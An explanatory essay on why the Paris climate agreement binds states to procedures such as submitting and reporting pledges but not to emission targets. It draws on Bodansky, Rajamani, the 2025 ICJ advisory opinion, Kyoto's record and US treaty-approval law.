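# How the Paris climate agreement came to bind procedures but not targets, and whether an AI agreement would follow it

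## What does it mean to call the Paris Agreement partly binding?

The Paris Agreement is an international climate treaty that governments adopted on 12 December 2015 and that came into force on 4 November 2016. Every state that joins must submit a climate pledge, explain it, report on its progress and submit a new pledge every five years. But it has no legal duty to reach the target it sets itself. Commentators have called this arrangement a hybrid, a voluntary scheme and even no law at all, and they disagree largely because they mean different things by "binding".

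### Background

The Agreement builds on a 1992 treaty, the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). The UNFCCC set the aim of keeping greenhouse gases in the atmosphere below dangerous levels, and it gave all its parties (the states that have joined it) general duties to adopt climate policies and report their emissions. The parties meet each year as the Conference of the Parties (COP), the treaty's highest governing body. The Paris meeting was the twenty-first, or COP21.

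Before the Paris Agreement, states had tried two other designs. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 put legally binding limits on the emissions of developed countries alone. The Copenhagen Accord of 2009 was a political agreement under which states made pledges without legal force. Daniel Bodansky (2021), in *Paris Agreement*, an introductory note for the United Nations, describes the 2015 treaty as a "Goldilocks" solution between the two. Bodansky, an American law professor and former climate change coordinator at the US State Department, attended the Paris conference as an adviser to a think tank.

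A pledge under the Agreement is formally called a nationally determined contribution (NDC). Each state writes its own, and other states do not negotiate its content. More than 180 states had submitted a first version before the conference opened, and the documents differed widely. Lavanya Rajamani notes in *The 2015 Paris Agreement* (2016) that the European Union's covered only emission cuts, while India's and Gabon's covered all the areas under negotiation, such as finance and adaptation to a changing climate. Rajamani, an Indian scholar of international law, was on the UNFCCC secretariat's drafting and advisory team in Paris.

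States disagreed over what legal force the pledges should have. The European Union and the small island states, which are among the countries most exposed to climate change, wanted each state to have a legal duty to carry out its pledge. The United States supported binding rules on submitting pledges and reporting on them, but opposed a duty to implement or achieve them, partly because the president needed an agreement he could join without a new Senate vote. China and India, which had no emission limits under Kyoto, also refused any legal obligation to deliver a result. In 2011, India had been the last major country to resist a binding instrument of any kind.

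### Legal form and legal character

In *The Legal Character of the Paris Agreement* (2016), Bodansky traces much of the confusion to seven issues that people tend to conflate. The two that matter most for understanding the Agreement are legal form, which is whether the instrument as a whole is a treaty under international law, and legal character, which is whether a particular provision in it creates a legal obligation.

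The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 treaty that sets the rules for other treaties, defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is "governed by international law", whatever its title. The Paris Agreement meets this definition. The clearest evidence is in its closing articles, which contain clauses that make sense only in a treaty. They provide for ratification and set a threshold for entry into force (55 parties that together account for 55 per cent of global emissions). They forbid reservations, so a state cannot join while exempting itself from particular clauses. A state may give notice of withdrawal only after three years, and must then wait another year to leave.

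A provision creates a legal duty only if it is written in mandatory terms and belongs to a binding instrument, such as a treaty. A treaty can contain recommendations, statements of fact and shared opinions alongside obligations, and the general rule that states must perform their treaties in good faith does not turn a recommendation into a duty. The Copenhagen Accord used the word "shall", but this created no obligation because the Accord was not a treaty.

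Bodansky's other five issues are precision, use by courts, enforcement, other forms of accountability, and domestic approval. Each can vary independently of whether a provision is binding. Article 12, for instance, obliges parties to cooperate on climate education "as appropriate", which leaves them almost free to do as they like. A pledge to cut emissions by a stated percentage by a stated year is far more exact, yet the state has no legal duty to meet it.

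Most international agreements provide for little enforcement, which usually means penalties. The Paris Agreement sets up a committee to promote compliance that can open proceedings when a party fails to submit an NDC. But the Agreement requires the committee to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive", so it cannot punish the party. States sometimes punish conduct that breaks no law. For example, the US Pelly Amendment provides for trade sanctions against countries that undermine an international conservation programme, even if they have violated no legal duty.

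A rule can bind a state even if no court has jurisdiction over that state. Whether a national court can apply the Paris Agreement depends on the country. States can also be held accountable under a text that is not legally binding. Bodansky's example is the Helsinki Declaration of 1975, which was expressly non-legal but became one of the most successful human rights instruments. Regular review conferences drew international attention to the Soviet bloc's human rights record and gave campaigners there something to organise around.

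A rule can be legally binding without being precise or being enforced by courts or penalties. Bodansky admits that it is difficult, perhaps impossible, to say what "binding" then means without being circular. He falls back on the British legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, for whom a rule is law when the officials who apply it regard compliance as required rather than optional. This definition may seem thin, but governments acted as if bindingness mattered, and that belief shaped the negotiations whether or not it was justified.

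Unlike Bodansky, Rajamani counts precision and oversight as parts of legal character, along with a provision's position in the text, the actor it addresses, its wording, and whether it sets any standard of behaviour. She treats bindingness as a matter of degree, from hard obligations through soft ones to what she calls "non-obligations". Her scale better shows how much pressure a clause puts on a state, but Bodansky's narrower definition is easier to apply when the question is simply whether a state has broken the law.

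### How the verbs and subjects work

The verb is usually the best guide to what a provision does. The table lists the Agreement's main verbs in rough order of force, with how Bodansky and Rajamani interpreted them in 2016.

| Wording | Clause in the Agreement | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| "shall" | "Each Party shall communicate a nationally determined contribution every five years" (Article 4.9) | Legal obligation |
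| "will" | Each new pledge "will represent a progression" beyond the last (Article 4.3) | Strong expectation |
| "should" | "Each Party should also provide information" on climate impacts (Article 13.8) | Recommendation |
| "are encouraged to" | "Other Parties are encouraged to provide" finance (Article 9.2) | Weaker recommendation |
| "recognize" | "Parties recognize that adaptation is a global challenge" (Article 7.2) | Shared view, with no demand on anyone |

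A single word can determine whether a paragraph of the Paris Agreement is binding. Under Article 13.7, each party "shall" provide certain information, including an inventory of its emissions. Under Article 13.8, each party "should" provide information on climate impacts. Leaving out the inventory therefore breaks the treaty, but leaving out the information on impacts does not, because providing it is only recommended. The choice between "shall" and "should" in Article 4.4 nearly stopped the deal in the last hours of negotiation.

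The subject of the sentence matters too. "Each Party", as in Article 4.9, puts the duty on every state separately. "Parties" often indicates a shared duty, as in Article 12, where "Parties shall cooperate" on education, and this makes it hard to say which state is in breach when little happens. The drafters were not consistent, however. Article 4.13 also uses the plural, in "Parties shall account for" their pledges, but Bodansky reads it in context as a duty on each state. Other sentences have no actor, such as "Support shall be provided to developing country Parties" in Article 4.5, where the verb is mandatory but nobody is named who must pay. Rajamani points out that this leaves room for the money to come from international institutions or private firms.

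The Paris Agreement binds states to procedures but not to targets. Most of the duties that it says an individual state "shall" carry out are procedural: to prepare and submit an NDC, supply the information needed to understand it, renew it every five years, account for it, and report regularly on emissions and progress. Outside experts then review the reports. Each state decides what to pledge, and nothing in the text obliges it to achieve that pledge.

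A stricter and more authoritative reading came in July 2025, when the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, answered a General Assembly request about states' climate obligations (*Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice*, 2025). The court held that "will" in Article 4.3 is prescriptive, so states have only limited discretion over what they pledge. Each pledge must reflect the state's highest possible ambition, and the pledges together must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C. The court also held that each state must take measures "reasonably capable of achieving" its own pledge.

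The court required states to make their best efforts to carry out their NDCs, but not to guarantee success. Lawyers distinguish an obligation of result, which a state breaches by failing to produce the required outcome, from an obligation of conduct, which it breaches by not trying hard enough. Submitting an NDC is an obligation of result, while carrying it out is an obligation of conduct. A government therefore breaks the treaty if it fails to submit an NDC, but not if it does everything in its power and still misses its target.

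The court agreed with Rajamani that the duty to pursue domestic climate measures is individual. Bodansky had argued in 2016 that it might be collective, since the sentence says "Parties". The court went further than either scholar by reading "will" in Article 4.3 as prescriptive. That reading is hard to reconcile with Rajamani's report that negotiators considered "shall" for the clause and rejected it. An advisory opinion does not itself bind states, but this one carries weight, partly because it was unanimous, which the American Society of International Law's note *The ICJ's Opinion on Climate Change* describes as rare. In a later article on the opinion, Rajamani argues that the court strengthened the legal character of the duties to cut emissions, but that national discretion still dominates oversight and review, which may dilute the practical effect. The procedures therefore remain binding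 and the targets non-binding, but states now have a firmer duty of effort.

### Two meanings of "treaty"

Much of the public confusion in 2015 came from the word "treaty". That November the US secretary of state, John Kerry, said that the outcome in Paris would "definitely not be a treaty". The French president, François Hollande, replied, "If the deal is not legally binding, there is no accord". Bodansky's primer, published as the conference was starting, suggests that the two men may have been using different definitions.

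In international law, a treaty is any written agreement between states that international law governs. In US constitutional usage, the word covers only agreements that the president sends to the Senate under Article II of the Constitution, which need the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. The United States joins most international agreements by other routes, as "executive agreements". Other countries regard these as treaties too, and the United States owes them the same obligations whichever route the president chooses. Kerry could therefore say that Paris would not be a treaty in the American sense without denying that it would be one in the international sense.

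The same sensitivity may explain the document's name, though the choice made no legal difference. Rajamani says negotiators chose "Agreement" over "Protocol" in deference to the United States, where "protocol" had bad associations. Bodansky thinks some states may also have wanted to avoid suggesting that the new instrument was subordinate to the UNFCCC. China wanted the opposite, and argued until the final hours for a title that included the words "Under the Framework Convention".

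### Is it law at all?

Some international lawyers thought the Agreement was not law in any useful sense. Anne-Marie Slaughter (2015), a former president of the American Society of International Law, compared it with what she called the gold standard: a binding document with rules that courts can enforce, sanctions for violations, and ratification by national parliaments. The Agreement was "none of these things", she wrote, but "essentially a statement of good intentions", and "It is not law." She meant this as praise, because she thought fixed commitments could not keep up with a fast-changing problem or suit 195 very different countries. She expected governments to compete to outdo one another once they no longer had to fear lawsuits.

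Richard Falk (2016), in *'Voluntary' International Law and the Paris Agreement*, described the Agreement similarly but was more pessimistic. He called compliance with the pledged cuts "an unmistakably voluntary undertaking" and wrote that the Agreement lacked "even an obligation to comply". He understood that it was voluntary because the US Congress could block anything stronger, and without the United States the effort would be wasted. But he feared that states would make minimal pledges and rely on the efforts of others. He thought public shaming would do little to stop them because governments seldom criticise one another openly unless they are already hostile.

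Bodansky replied to both in his 2016 article. He wrote that Slaughter had confused legal form with enforceability and with domestic approval. He granted that the Agreement has no enforcement machinery, that some national courts cannot apply it and that some parliaments need not vote on it, but none of these determines whether it is a treaty. The Agreement is a treaty that creates legal obligations, and compliance with them is not voluntary.

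Bodansky has the stronger legal argument. The court's 2025 opinion supports him, since it treats the Agreement as legally binding and a failure to submit an NDC as a breach. Slaughter's column was also mistaken in saying that states were encouraged but not required to submit increasingly stringent pledges. Whether each pledge had to be stricter than the last was open to argument in 2015, but Article 4.9 clearly required a new one every five years. Falk cited diplomatic immunity as a "non-obligatory" norm that states nevertheless respect, but immunity is a binding rule of international law that is hard to enforce. His example confuses whether a rule is binding with whether it can be enforced, the distinction Bodansky wanted to preserve.

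Falk was more accurate about the targets. His phrase about a voluntary undertaking referred to the pledged cuts, and Bodansky agrees that states have no obligation to achieve those. The legal correction also doesn't show whether Slaughter's hopes or Falk's fears were the better forecast. Bodansky concludes that nobody can say definitively how much it matters that the Agreement is binding.

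## Why did negotiators give up binding targets of the Kyoto kind?

Governments have concluded three UN climate treaties since 1992, and only the Kyoto Protocol put legally binding limits on national emissions. The countries that stayed in it met their limits. But they produced only about a quarter of the world's emissions when the Protocol came into force in 2005, because the United States had refused to join and developing countries had no limits. When governments tried to replace Kyoto with something broader, they could not agree on a treaty and settled for voluntary pledges. People who took part still disagree about how much the targets' legal force was to blame.

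### From an aim to a legal limit

In the 1992 UNFCCC, developed countries accepted only the aim of returning their greenhouse gas emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. The drafters worded Article 4.2 so that a country could miss this level without breaking an obligation. Bodansky considers the legal character of the targets perhaps the hardest issue in those negotiations. According to *Summary report, 28 March* (1995), by the specialist reporting service Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the negotiating committee already wanted a text that a broad majority could support, and avoided specific policies that might limit participation.

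At their first conference, in Berlin in 1995, the parties agreed that the aim was inadequate but disagreed about who should do more. The small island states proposed that developed countries cut their carbon dioxide emissions to 20 per cent below 1990 levels by 2005, with no new duties for developing countries. India disliked parts of this proposal but agreed with the exemption. It wanted a protocol that put commitments only on the countries listed in Annex I of the UNFCCC, which were the former Soviet Union, the countries of eastern Europe and the rich members of the OECD. Germany argued that other states could be expected to take on commitments only after the industrialised countries had agreed to cuts.

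The conference ended with the Berlin Mandate, which opened talks on stronger commitments for the Annex I countries. Governments agreed not to introduce new commitments for developing countries, according to India Environment Portal's *A mandate for the future* (1996). The Mandate left open whether the new targets would be legally binding.

The United States did much to settle that question. At the second conference, in Geneva in July 1996, it supported a legally binding agreement for the first time, which the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 8–19 July 1996* (1996) called a significant shift. The Congressional Research Service's *Global Climate Change* (1996) reports that ministers based their declaration on a US policy statement that sought "legally binding, medium-term targets". In the UNFCCC's *Ministerial Declaration* (1996), they told negotiators to produce "quantified legally-binding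 objectives" with set dates. *Aiming Towards 'Legally-Binding Objectives'?* (Raghavan, 1996) reported that Australia and Japan were among the countries opposed, and that the conference only took note of the text. But a large majority supported it, and the talks went ahead on that basis.

### How Kyoto worked

Governments adopted the *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* in December 1997. Article 3 says that Annex I parties "shall" keep their emissions within "assigned amounts", with the aim of cutting their total emissions to at least 5 per cent below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. Governments negotiated a percentage target for each country and listed it in an annex. According to the UNFCCC's *Text of the Kyoto Protocol*, 37 industrialised countries and the European Community had binding targets.

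Officials calculated a country's assigned amount by multiplying its 1990 emissions by its target percentage, then by five. A country that emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990 and had a target of 93 per cent, which was the US figure, could emit 465 million tonnes over the five years. It could exceed 93 million tonnes in some years if it emitted less in others.

A country could also exceed its limit at home and still comply. It could buy spare allowances from another developed country, or earn credits by paying for projects that cut emissions elsewhere, including in developing countries under the clean development mechanism. A country that emitted less than its limit could carry the difference forward to the next period.

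Expert teams reviewed each country's annual emissions inventory. A compliance committee's enforcement branch could rule on whether a country had met its emission limit, had done the reporting needed to check it, and was eligible to take part in emissions trading. Jacob Werksman, a lead negotiator for the European Union in Paris, describes the Kyoto system as authorised to impose binding sanctions (*Remarks on the International Legal Character of the Paris Agreement*, 2020). None of this applied to the emissions of developing countries. Article 10 reaffirmed their general duties under the UNFCCC "without introducing any new commitments".

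### The Senate's two conditions

On 25 July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate passed the Byrd-Hagel Resolution, which stated what kind of treaty it would oppose. Senators Robert Byrd of West Virginia and Chuck Hagel of Nebraska sponsored the resolution. The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997) records 95 votes in favour, none against and five senators not voting.

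The US Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997) set two conditions for any climate agreement the United States might sign, at Kyoto or later. If the agreement gave developed countries new commitments to limit or reduce emissions, it also had to give developing countries "new specific scheduled commitments" within the same compliance period. It also must not seriously harm the US economy. The Senate wanted any treaty sent to it for approval to come with a detailed account of its costs and of the laws needed to carry it out.

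The Senate objected to unequal treatment of developed and developing countries, which senators thought would lead to American job losses and put the country at a disadvantage in trade. It did not object to binding targets as such. The resolution's first condition called for more commitments with timetables, and the phrase "limit or reduce" allowed a developing country to slow the growth of its emissions without cutting them. In *What Happened to Byrd-Hagel?*, Susan Biniaz, formerly the State Department's lead climate lawyer, similarly describes the resolution as aimed at an agreement with legally binding emissions commitments for developed countries and none for developing countries in the same period.

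The resolution had no legal force. Byrd introduced it as a "sense-of-the-Senate resolution" (Congressional Record, 1997), a formal statement of opinion. A federal law must pass both houses of Congress and normally needs the president's signature, and only the Senate had voted on this text. President Bill Clinton could still negotiate and sign a treaty that broke the first condition, and he did. But he could not ratify Kyoto as an Article II treaty if 34 of the 100 senators voted against it.

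Clinton never sent Kyoto to the Senate, and his successor, George W. Bush, rejected it in 2001. In *The Paris Agreement on Climate Change*, the political scientist Manjana Milkoreit quotes a letter in which Bush complained that the Protocol "exempts 80 percent of the world", including China and India, and would seriously harm the US economy. She notes that this position matched the Senate's resolution. She also argues that the episode damaged later negotiations because other governments had watched the United States shape a treaty, sign it and abandon it, and became wary of American promises.

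### How the remaining countries performed

The European Union persuaded enough countries, most importantly Russia, to bring Kyoto into force without the United States. Kyoto's limits then covered a quarter of world emissions, little more than the 23 per cent that the United States alone had produced in 1997.

The countries that remained in the Protocol all met their targets, some by using its trading and credit schemes. *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) used the final emissions data for 2008 to 2012 to check all 36 countries that took full part. Nine of them, including Japan, Spain and Norway, emitted more than their targets allowed and made up the difference through the schemes. Their combined excess was only around 1 per cent of the yearly emissions that the Protocol capped.

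As a group, the countries beat their combined target by 2.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, mostly for reasons other than climate policy. Russia and its neighbours had targets based on their emissions in 1990, before much of their industry closed after the collapse of communism. This left them with large allowances they did not need, which critics called "hot air". Shishlov and colleagues estimate this at 2.2 billion tonnes a year. They also calculate that the group's surplus would have been 1 billion tonnes smaller if the United States and Canada had taken part. Removing the hot air or including the two countries would not have been enough on its own to put the group over its limit. Adding the two figures suggests that both changes together would have done so, if American and Canadian emissions had stayed the same.

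Canada's withdrawal in 2011 showed that the Protocol's sanctions worked only on countries that chose to stay. Canada was on course to exceed its emissions target by a wide margin, and Milkoreit writes that it withdrew to avoid penalties. Japan, Russia and New Zealand remained in the Protocol but refused new targets for the period after 2012.

Compliance also did little to slow the rise in world emissions. *The Paris Agreement and the new logic of international climate politics* (Falkner 2016) gives three reasons why the model failed. A fixed target gave countries no incentive to keep cutting once they had met it. The attempt to agree a second set of binding targets turned into a fight over how to share the costs. And the strict division between Annex I countries and all others made it hard to deal with the emerging economies, whose emissions were rising fastest. China, which had no binding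 target, became the world's largest emitter in 2006.

### From Copenhagen to Cancún

Kyoto's first set of targets was due to run out in 2012, and governments meant to agree on a successor at Copenhagen in December 2009. The mandate for the talks did not specify the successor's legal form, but many delegates hoped for a new treaty that would cover more countries.

The Obama administration expected the Senate to reject any new climate treaty, so it proposed that every country, rich or poor, write its own pledge and submit it to international review. The pledges would have no legal force. Todd Stern, the chief US negotiator, said that this time the country needed its "international and domestic postures in sync". Many other governments still wanted a treaty on the Kyoto model, and the two sides still disagreed after two weeks of talks.

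As the conference was collapsing, Obama met the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa behind closed doors, and after midnight they agreed on the outline of a deal. They had quarrelled over outside review of pledges, but all of them wanted to avoid binding emissions limits. The resulting twelve-paragraph Copenhagen Accord contained voluntary pledges and a promise by developed countries to raise up to $100 billion a year by 2020 for climate action in developing countries. Falkner points out that this was the first time the major developing emitters had shown they were willing to contribute before developed countries had fully met their own commitments.

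The conference as a whole did not adopt the Accord. Many developing countries objected that a handful of leaders had written it in secret, that it placed similar duties on rich and poor countries, and that voluntary pledges would not protect the climate. Ian Fry, who represented the Pacific island state of Tuvalu, was furious. Few delegates had reason to trust an American pledge, since the United States had signed the Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it.

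A year later in Cancún, the parties put the main elements of the Accord into formal COP decisions. These were not legally binding either, yet governments celebrated them. Bodansky attributes the change of mood to more realistic expectations. The UN climate regime then ran on two tracks up to 2020. The developed countries still willing negotiated a second round of binding Kyoto targets, and everyone else made voluntary pledges.

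### Did binding targets keep countries out?

During the Paris Agreement negotiations, some delegates and academics said Kyoto had, in Werksman's phrase, "scared Parties away". Some still hold this view. Katherine Browne, a research fellow at the Stockholm Environment Institute, wrote in *The Paris Agreement's weakness is also its strength* (2025) that Kyoto failed in large part because it had "actual teeth".

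The effect of a climate agreement depends on how many large emitters join, how much each promises and how well they keep their promises. Legal force may improve compliance, but Bodansky warns that it can also lead states to stay out or promise less, and the loss may outweigh the gain.

Kyoto's record gives this some support. Canada left when it faced penalties, and three other countries turned down a second round. The United States, China and India, which had never had a binding limit, accepted a system of pledges in Copenhagen. Kyoto set targets for fewer than 40 countries, while more than 180 states had submitted pledges by the time the Paris conference opened.

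These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of legal force, however, because the negotiators changed several things at once.

| | Kyoto Protocol | Copenhagen and Cancún |
|---|---|---|
| Countries with targets or pledges | Developed countries only | Developed and developing countries |
| How they were set | By negotiation between governments | By each government for itself |
| Legal force | Binding | Not binding |
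| Consequence of falling short | Possible sanctions | No sanctions |

A government that would refuse a binding target negotiated with others might accept one it had written for itself. Before the Paris conference, the European Union and Norway both described their own pledges as internationally legally binding, according to *Cracking the American Climate Negotiators' Hidden Code* (Wirth, 2016). The countries that refused a second round of Kyoto targets often said that the Protocol could achieve little without the United States and China, so they were partly reacting to the absence of others. Removing legal force also did not guarantee agreement, since many governments rejected non-binding pledges in 2009 and accepted them in 2015.

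A second explanation is that Kyoto failed because it exempted the large developing countries. The exemption was the immediate cause, but it was itself a result of making the targets binding. The Senate and Bush both gave the exemption as a main objection, and neither asked for weaker legal obligations. In principle, a treaty with binding limits for China and India as well could have met the Senate's first condition, but neither country would agree to one. India had insisted in Berlin that only Annex I countries take on commitments, and in Copenhagen China and India still opposed binding limits for themselves. As long as targets were binding, developing countries would accept a treaty only if it exempted them, and the Senate would reject a treaty that did.

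Supporters of a binding treaty preferred a third explanation. According to Werksman, they argued that Kyoto failed because the United States and other major economies were unwilling to act on climate change, whatever the treaty's legal form. Milkoreit likewise gives most weight to US domestic politics. She finds that Republican opposition in Congress was an obstacle to ratifying any new climate agreement from 1997 until 2015, even as renewable energy became cheaper and China overtook the United States in emissions. On this view, the Senate would have rejected even a treaty that included China, perhaps under the Senate's second condition, on economic harm. Nobody can be sure, because no president put a treaty with emission targets to a Senate vote.

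US politics did not rule out every design. In 1992 the Senate approved the UNFCCC, whose emissions target was only an aim. According to a post on Columbia Law School's climate law blog, even the Bush administration later sought an inclusive and flexible agreement with commitments from China, but it ran out of time and probably lacked the credibility to draw other countries away from the Kyoto model. US politics also cannot explain why India refused limits in 1995, two years before the Senate's resolution. The Senate could block only an agreement that needed its consent, and from 2009 the Obama administration tried to negotiate one that did not.

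## What could a US president accept without the Senate?

In 2015 Barack Obama could join a climate agreement without a new vote in Congress if its binding duties rested on legal authority he already had. Lawyers from both Democratic and Republican administrations thought he had enough authority to accept duties to submit a pledge and report on it, but most doubted he could accept a duty to cut emissions by a fixed amount. Some critics argued that even an agreement without binding targets needed the Senate's consent, while at least one former State Department lawyer thought Obama could have gone further than he did.

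### Three routes into an agreement

The US Constitution describes only the Article II route through the Senate. Bodansky (2015) explains in *Legal Options for U.S. Acceptance of a New Climate Change Agreement* that practice and court rulings have established other routes. Both houses of Congress can approve an agreement by ordinary majorities, before or after the president concludes it. The president can also accept an agreement without a new vote, relying on an existing statute, an existing treaty or his own constitutional powers.

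The choice of route can decide whether the country joins. After the First World War, a majority of senators voted for the Covenant of the League of Nations, but it needed two-thirds, so the United States stayed out. In 1993 the Senate approved the North American Free Trade Agreement by 61 votes to 38, which was too few for an Article II treaty but enough for an agreement that needs only a simple majority in each house.

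The United States now makes only a small share of its international agreements as Article II treaties. According to official figures cited by Wirth, it concluded about 17,300 executive agreements and about 1,100 Article II treaties from 1939 to 2013. The count of executive agreements does not show how often presidents acted alone, because it includes agreements that Congress authorised by statute, which Bodansky describes as the most common kind. For example, a standing law lets the secretary of state conclude postal treaties without going back to Congress each time.

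Neither kind of vote was realistic for a climate agreement in 2015, because Republicans controlled both houses and most of them opposed Obama's climate policy. John Bellinger, the State Department's legal adviser under George W. Bush, told Masters before the conference, in *Would a Paris Climate Deal Be Legally Binding on the U.S.?*, that the Senate had approved 163 treaties during Bush's eight years and only 13 under Obama. He blamed mostly Republican opposition, but also a lack of attention from the White House. Other governments understood the problem, and that June the French foreign minister, Laurent Fabius, told African delegates that the agreement had to avoid Congress, because "if it comes to the Congress, they will refuse".

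The remaining option was acceptance under existing authority, whose limits are uncertain because the courts have ruled on few cases. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld the Algiers Accords, which ended the Iran hostage crisis, although Congress had never voted on them. The court relied partly on related laws that suggested Congress wanted presidents to have wide discretion in settling claims with other countries. But in 1953 a federal appeals court had struck down an agreement with Canada on potato imports because it bypassed a procedure Congress had set.

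Harold Koh, Obama's first legal adviser at the State Department, argued in 2013 that two things strengthen a president's authority to act alone: some sign that Congress supports or at least tolerates the policy, and the country's ability to carry out the agreement under existing law. Bodansky applied this reasoning to the climate negotiations.

### Circular 175

A president who misjudges his authority can still bind the country. Under the Vienna Convention, a state cannot normally get out of an agreement by arguing that its leader broke domestic law by accepting it. The convention makes an exception for violations that would be obvious to any other government, but Bodansky thinks a US case would hardly ever qualify because the president's powers are unclear. A US court can review an agreement only after it is made, and a ruling that the president lacked authority does not release the country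 from it.

The State Department therefore checks the legal authority in advance, through a review called Circular 175 after the departmental circular that created it in 1955. Officials need approval from the secretary of state, or someone the secretary designates, before they negotiate or conclude almost any international agreement. They send a legal memorandum with their request that identifies the constitutional and statutory authority for the agreement and any new laws or regulations needed to carry it out. If the president accepts the agreement without a vote, the Case Act requires him to send Congress the text within 60 days of its entry into force.

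The department's manual lists eight factors for choosing a route:

1. how far the agreement involves commitments or risks for the nation as a whole
2. whether it is meant to affect state laws
3. whether it can take effect without new legislation
4. past US practice with similar agreements
5. the preference of Congress
6. how formal the agreement should be
7. how long it will last and how urgent it is
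8. international practice with similar agreements

Bodansky stresses that these factors guide the choice among lawful routes and do not limit the president's power. The manual does not say how to weigh them against one another, so lawyers could apply the same list to the Paris Agreement and reach opposite conclusions.

### What the Senate was told in 1992

Emission targets raised a problem that other duties did not, because an earlier administration had told senators it would expect to submit any protocol containing them to the Senate. In 1992, while the Senate was considering the UNFCCC, its Foreign Relations Committee asked George H.W. Bush's administration in writing whether the Senate would get to vote on later protocols. Officials said they would expect so, but that it would depend on the subject. When the committee asked about a protocol "containing targets and timetables", they answered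 that "we would expect such a protocol to be submitted to the Senate" (Groves 2016, *Paris Climate Promise*).

The committee recorded the same expectation in its report. The full Senate could have made this a condition of its consent to the UNFCCC but did not, so the expectation had no legal force. In the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *CleanLaw EP112 Transcript* (2026), Biniaz calls the assurance "not ironclad". Bodansky agreed that it did not bind later presidents, but he thought it was a reason to send the Senate any agreement with legally binding emission limits.

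As the Paris conference approached, Republican senators wanted to know whether the administration would honour this understanding. On 22 September 2015 Bob Corker, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, wrote to John Kerry to ask whether he would submit the new accord to the Senate as a treaty (Eule 2015, *Senator Corker Questions Secretary Kerry over Paris Climate Deal*). On 19 October the State Department wrote to Corker that it did not intend the US pledge to be an obligation under international law. It was "not seeking an agreement in which parties take on legally binding emissions targets", whether for the United States or any other country.

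Todd Stern appeared before a subcommittee the next day. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *2015 Paris International Climate Negotiations* (2015), he told the subcommittee's chairman, John Barrasso, that everyone at the time had understood "targets and timetables" in the 1992 assurance to mean legally binding ones. He agreed that the Paris Agreement should go to the Senate if it contained those, but thought non-binding targets were a different matter. He would not say which route the president would choose, because negotiators had not yet settled which provisions would be binding.

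Groves, a fellow at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, rejects this distinction, noting that the officials in 1992 stated no exception for non-binding targets. But the context supports Stern. The UNFCCC already contained a non-binding aim, with a level of emissions and a date for reaching it. According to Biniaz, Republicans were comfortable with the treaty because that aim was not binding, so it is hard to see why they would have worried about another like it. The assurance makes more sense as a response to their main concern, that a later agreement might turn the aim into a legal limit.

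### A working test for each duty

The administration had to judge the agreement duty by duty. Wirth (2016), in *Is the Paris Agreement on Climate Change a Legitimate Exercise*, identifies three sources of authority for the binding duties in the final text: the president's own powers, existing treaties and federal statutes. Bodansky had relied on the same three before the conference. They suggest a working test with three questions:

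1. Is the duty procedural? If it only requires the United States to exchange information with other governments, it falls within the president's power to conduct foreign relations.
2. Does it repeat or elaborate a duty in the UNFCCC? If so, the Senate's consent in 1992 arguably covers it.
3. Does it match existing US law? If the government can already do what the duty requires, the president does not need Congress to pass anything new.

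Wirth thought a single "yes" on the test gave a duty some legal support. Bodansky was more cautious, and thought the president's legal case would be much stronger if the agreement as a whole created only procedural duties, elaborated on the UNFCCC and fitted existing law. Recommendations did not need to pass the test, because a president can make political commitments without a Senate vote.

| Duty | Procedural? | Already in the UNFCCC? | Matches existing US law? |
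|---|---|---|---|
| Report on emissions and progress (Article 13.7) | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Provide climate finance (Article 9.1) | No | Yes | Yes, but Congress must vote the money |
| Achieve an emission target | No | No | Disputed |

Reporting was the easiest duty for a president to accept without the Senate. The UNFCCC already required the United States to publish an inventory of its emissions and report on the steps it was taking, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) compiled the inventory. Article 13.7 added a duty to provide the information needed to track progress towards the country's pledge. This was new, since the UNFCCC had no such pledges, but it was still an exchange of information.

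Article 9.1 of the Paris Agreement says that developed countries "shall provide financial resources" to developing countries "in continuation of their existing obligations under the Convention". Whether a president could accept this duty without the Senate depended on the second phrase. The United States and other rich countries had already accepted a binding duty to provide money under the UNFCCC, but they owed it collectively and the treaty set no amount. Officials had told the Senate in 1992 that Congress would need to approve funds from time to time.

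Before the conference, Bodansky had advised that a new binding financial duty would arguably need a vote, but that reaffirming the existing duty would not. Article 9.1 reaffirms the existing duty. The well-known figure of $100 billion a year appears in the accompanying conference decision, which is not legally binding. Congress could still refuse to provide any particular sum.

It was less clear whether a president could accept a duty to take domestic action without the Senate. Bodansky had warned that a commitment to implement the US pledge through domestic law would arguably need a vote, because the American target was not part of US law. Article 4.2 of the final text came close to such a commitment. It says that parties "shall pursue domestic mitigation measures" with the aim of achieving their pledges.

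The administration could reply that the UNFCCC already required the United States to implement programmes to limit its emissions. That answer was reasonable in 2016, but it has been harder to defend since the International Court of Justice held in 2025 that a state's measures must be reasonably capable of achieving its pledge. This standard is more demanding than anything the Senate clearly accepted in 1992, and it brings Article 4.2 of the Paris Agreement closer to the kind of duty Bodansky had warned about.

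A duty to achieve an emission target clearly failed the first two questions, because it required a result in the real economy and the UNFCCC's own target was only an aim. Like Stern, Bellinger distinguished between announcing a target and achieving one. He thought a duty to announce a target was too light to need the Senate's consent, but that the president needed that consent to oblige the country to achieve one. Wirth disagreed mainly about whether existing law could support a binding target.

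### Did the Paris Agreement need the Senate?

Obama accepted the Agreement as an executive agreement, which doesn't need the Senate's consent. The Congressional Research Service reports the executive branch's view that his constitutional authority to conduct foreign affairs allowed this. He and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, handed the documents joining their countries to the Agreement to the UN secretary-general on 3 September 2016.

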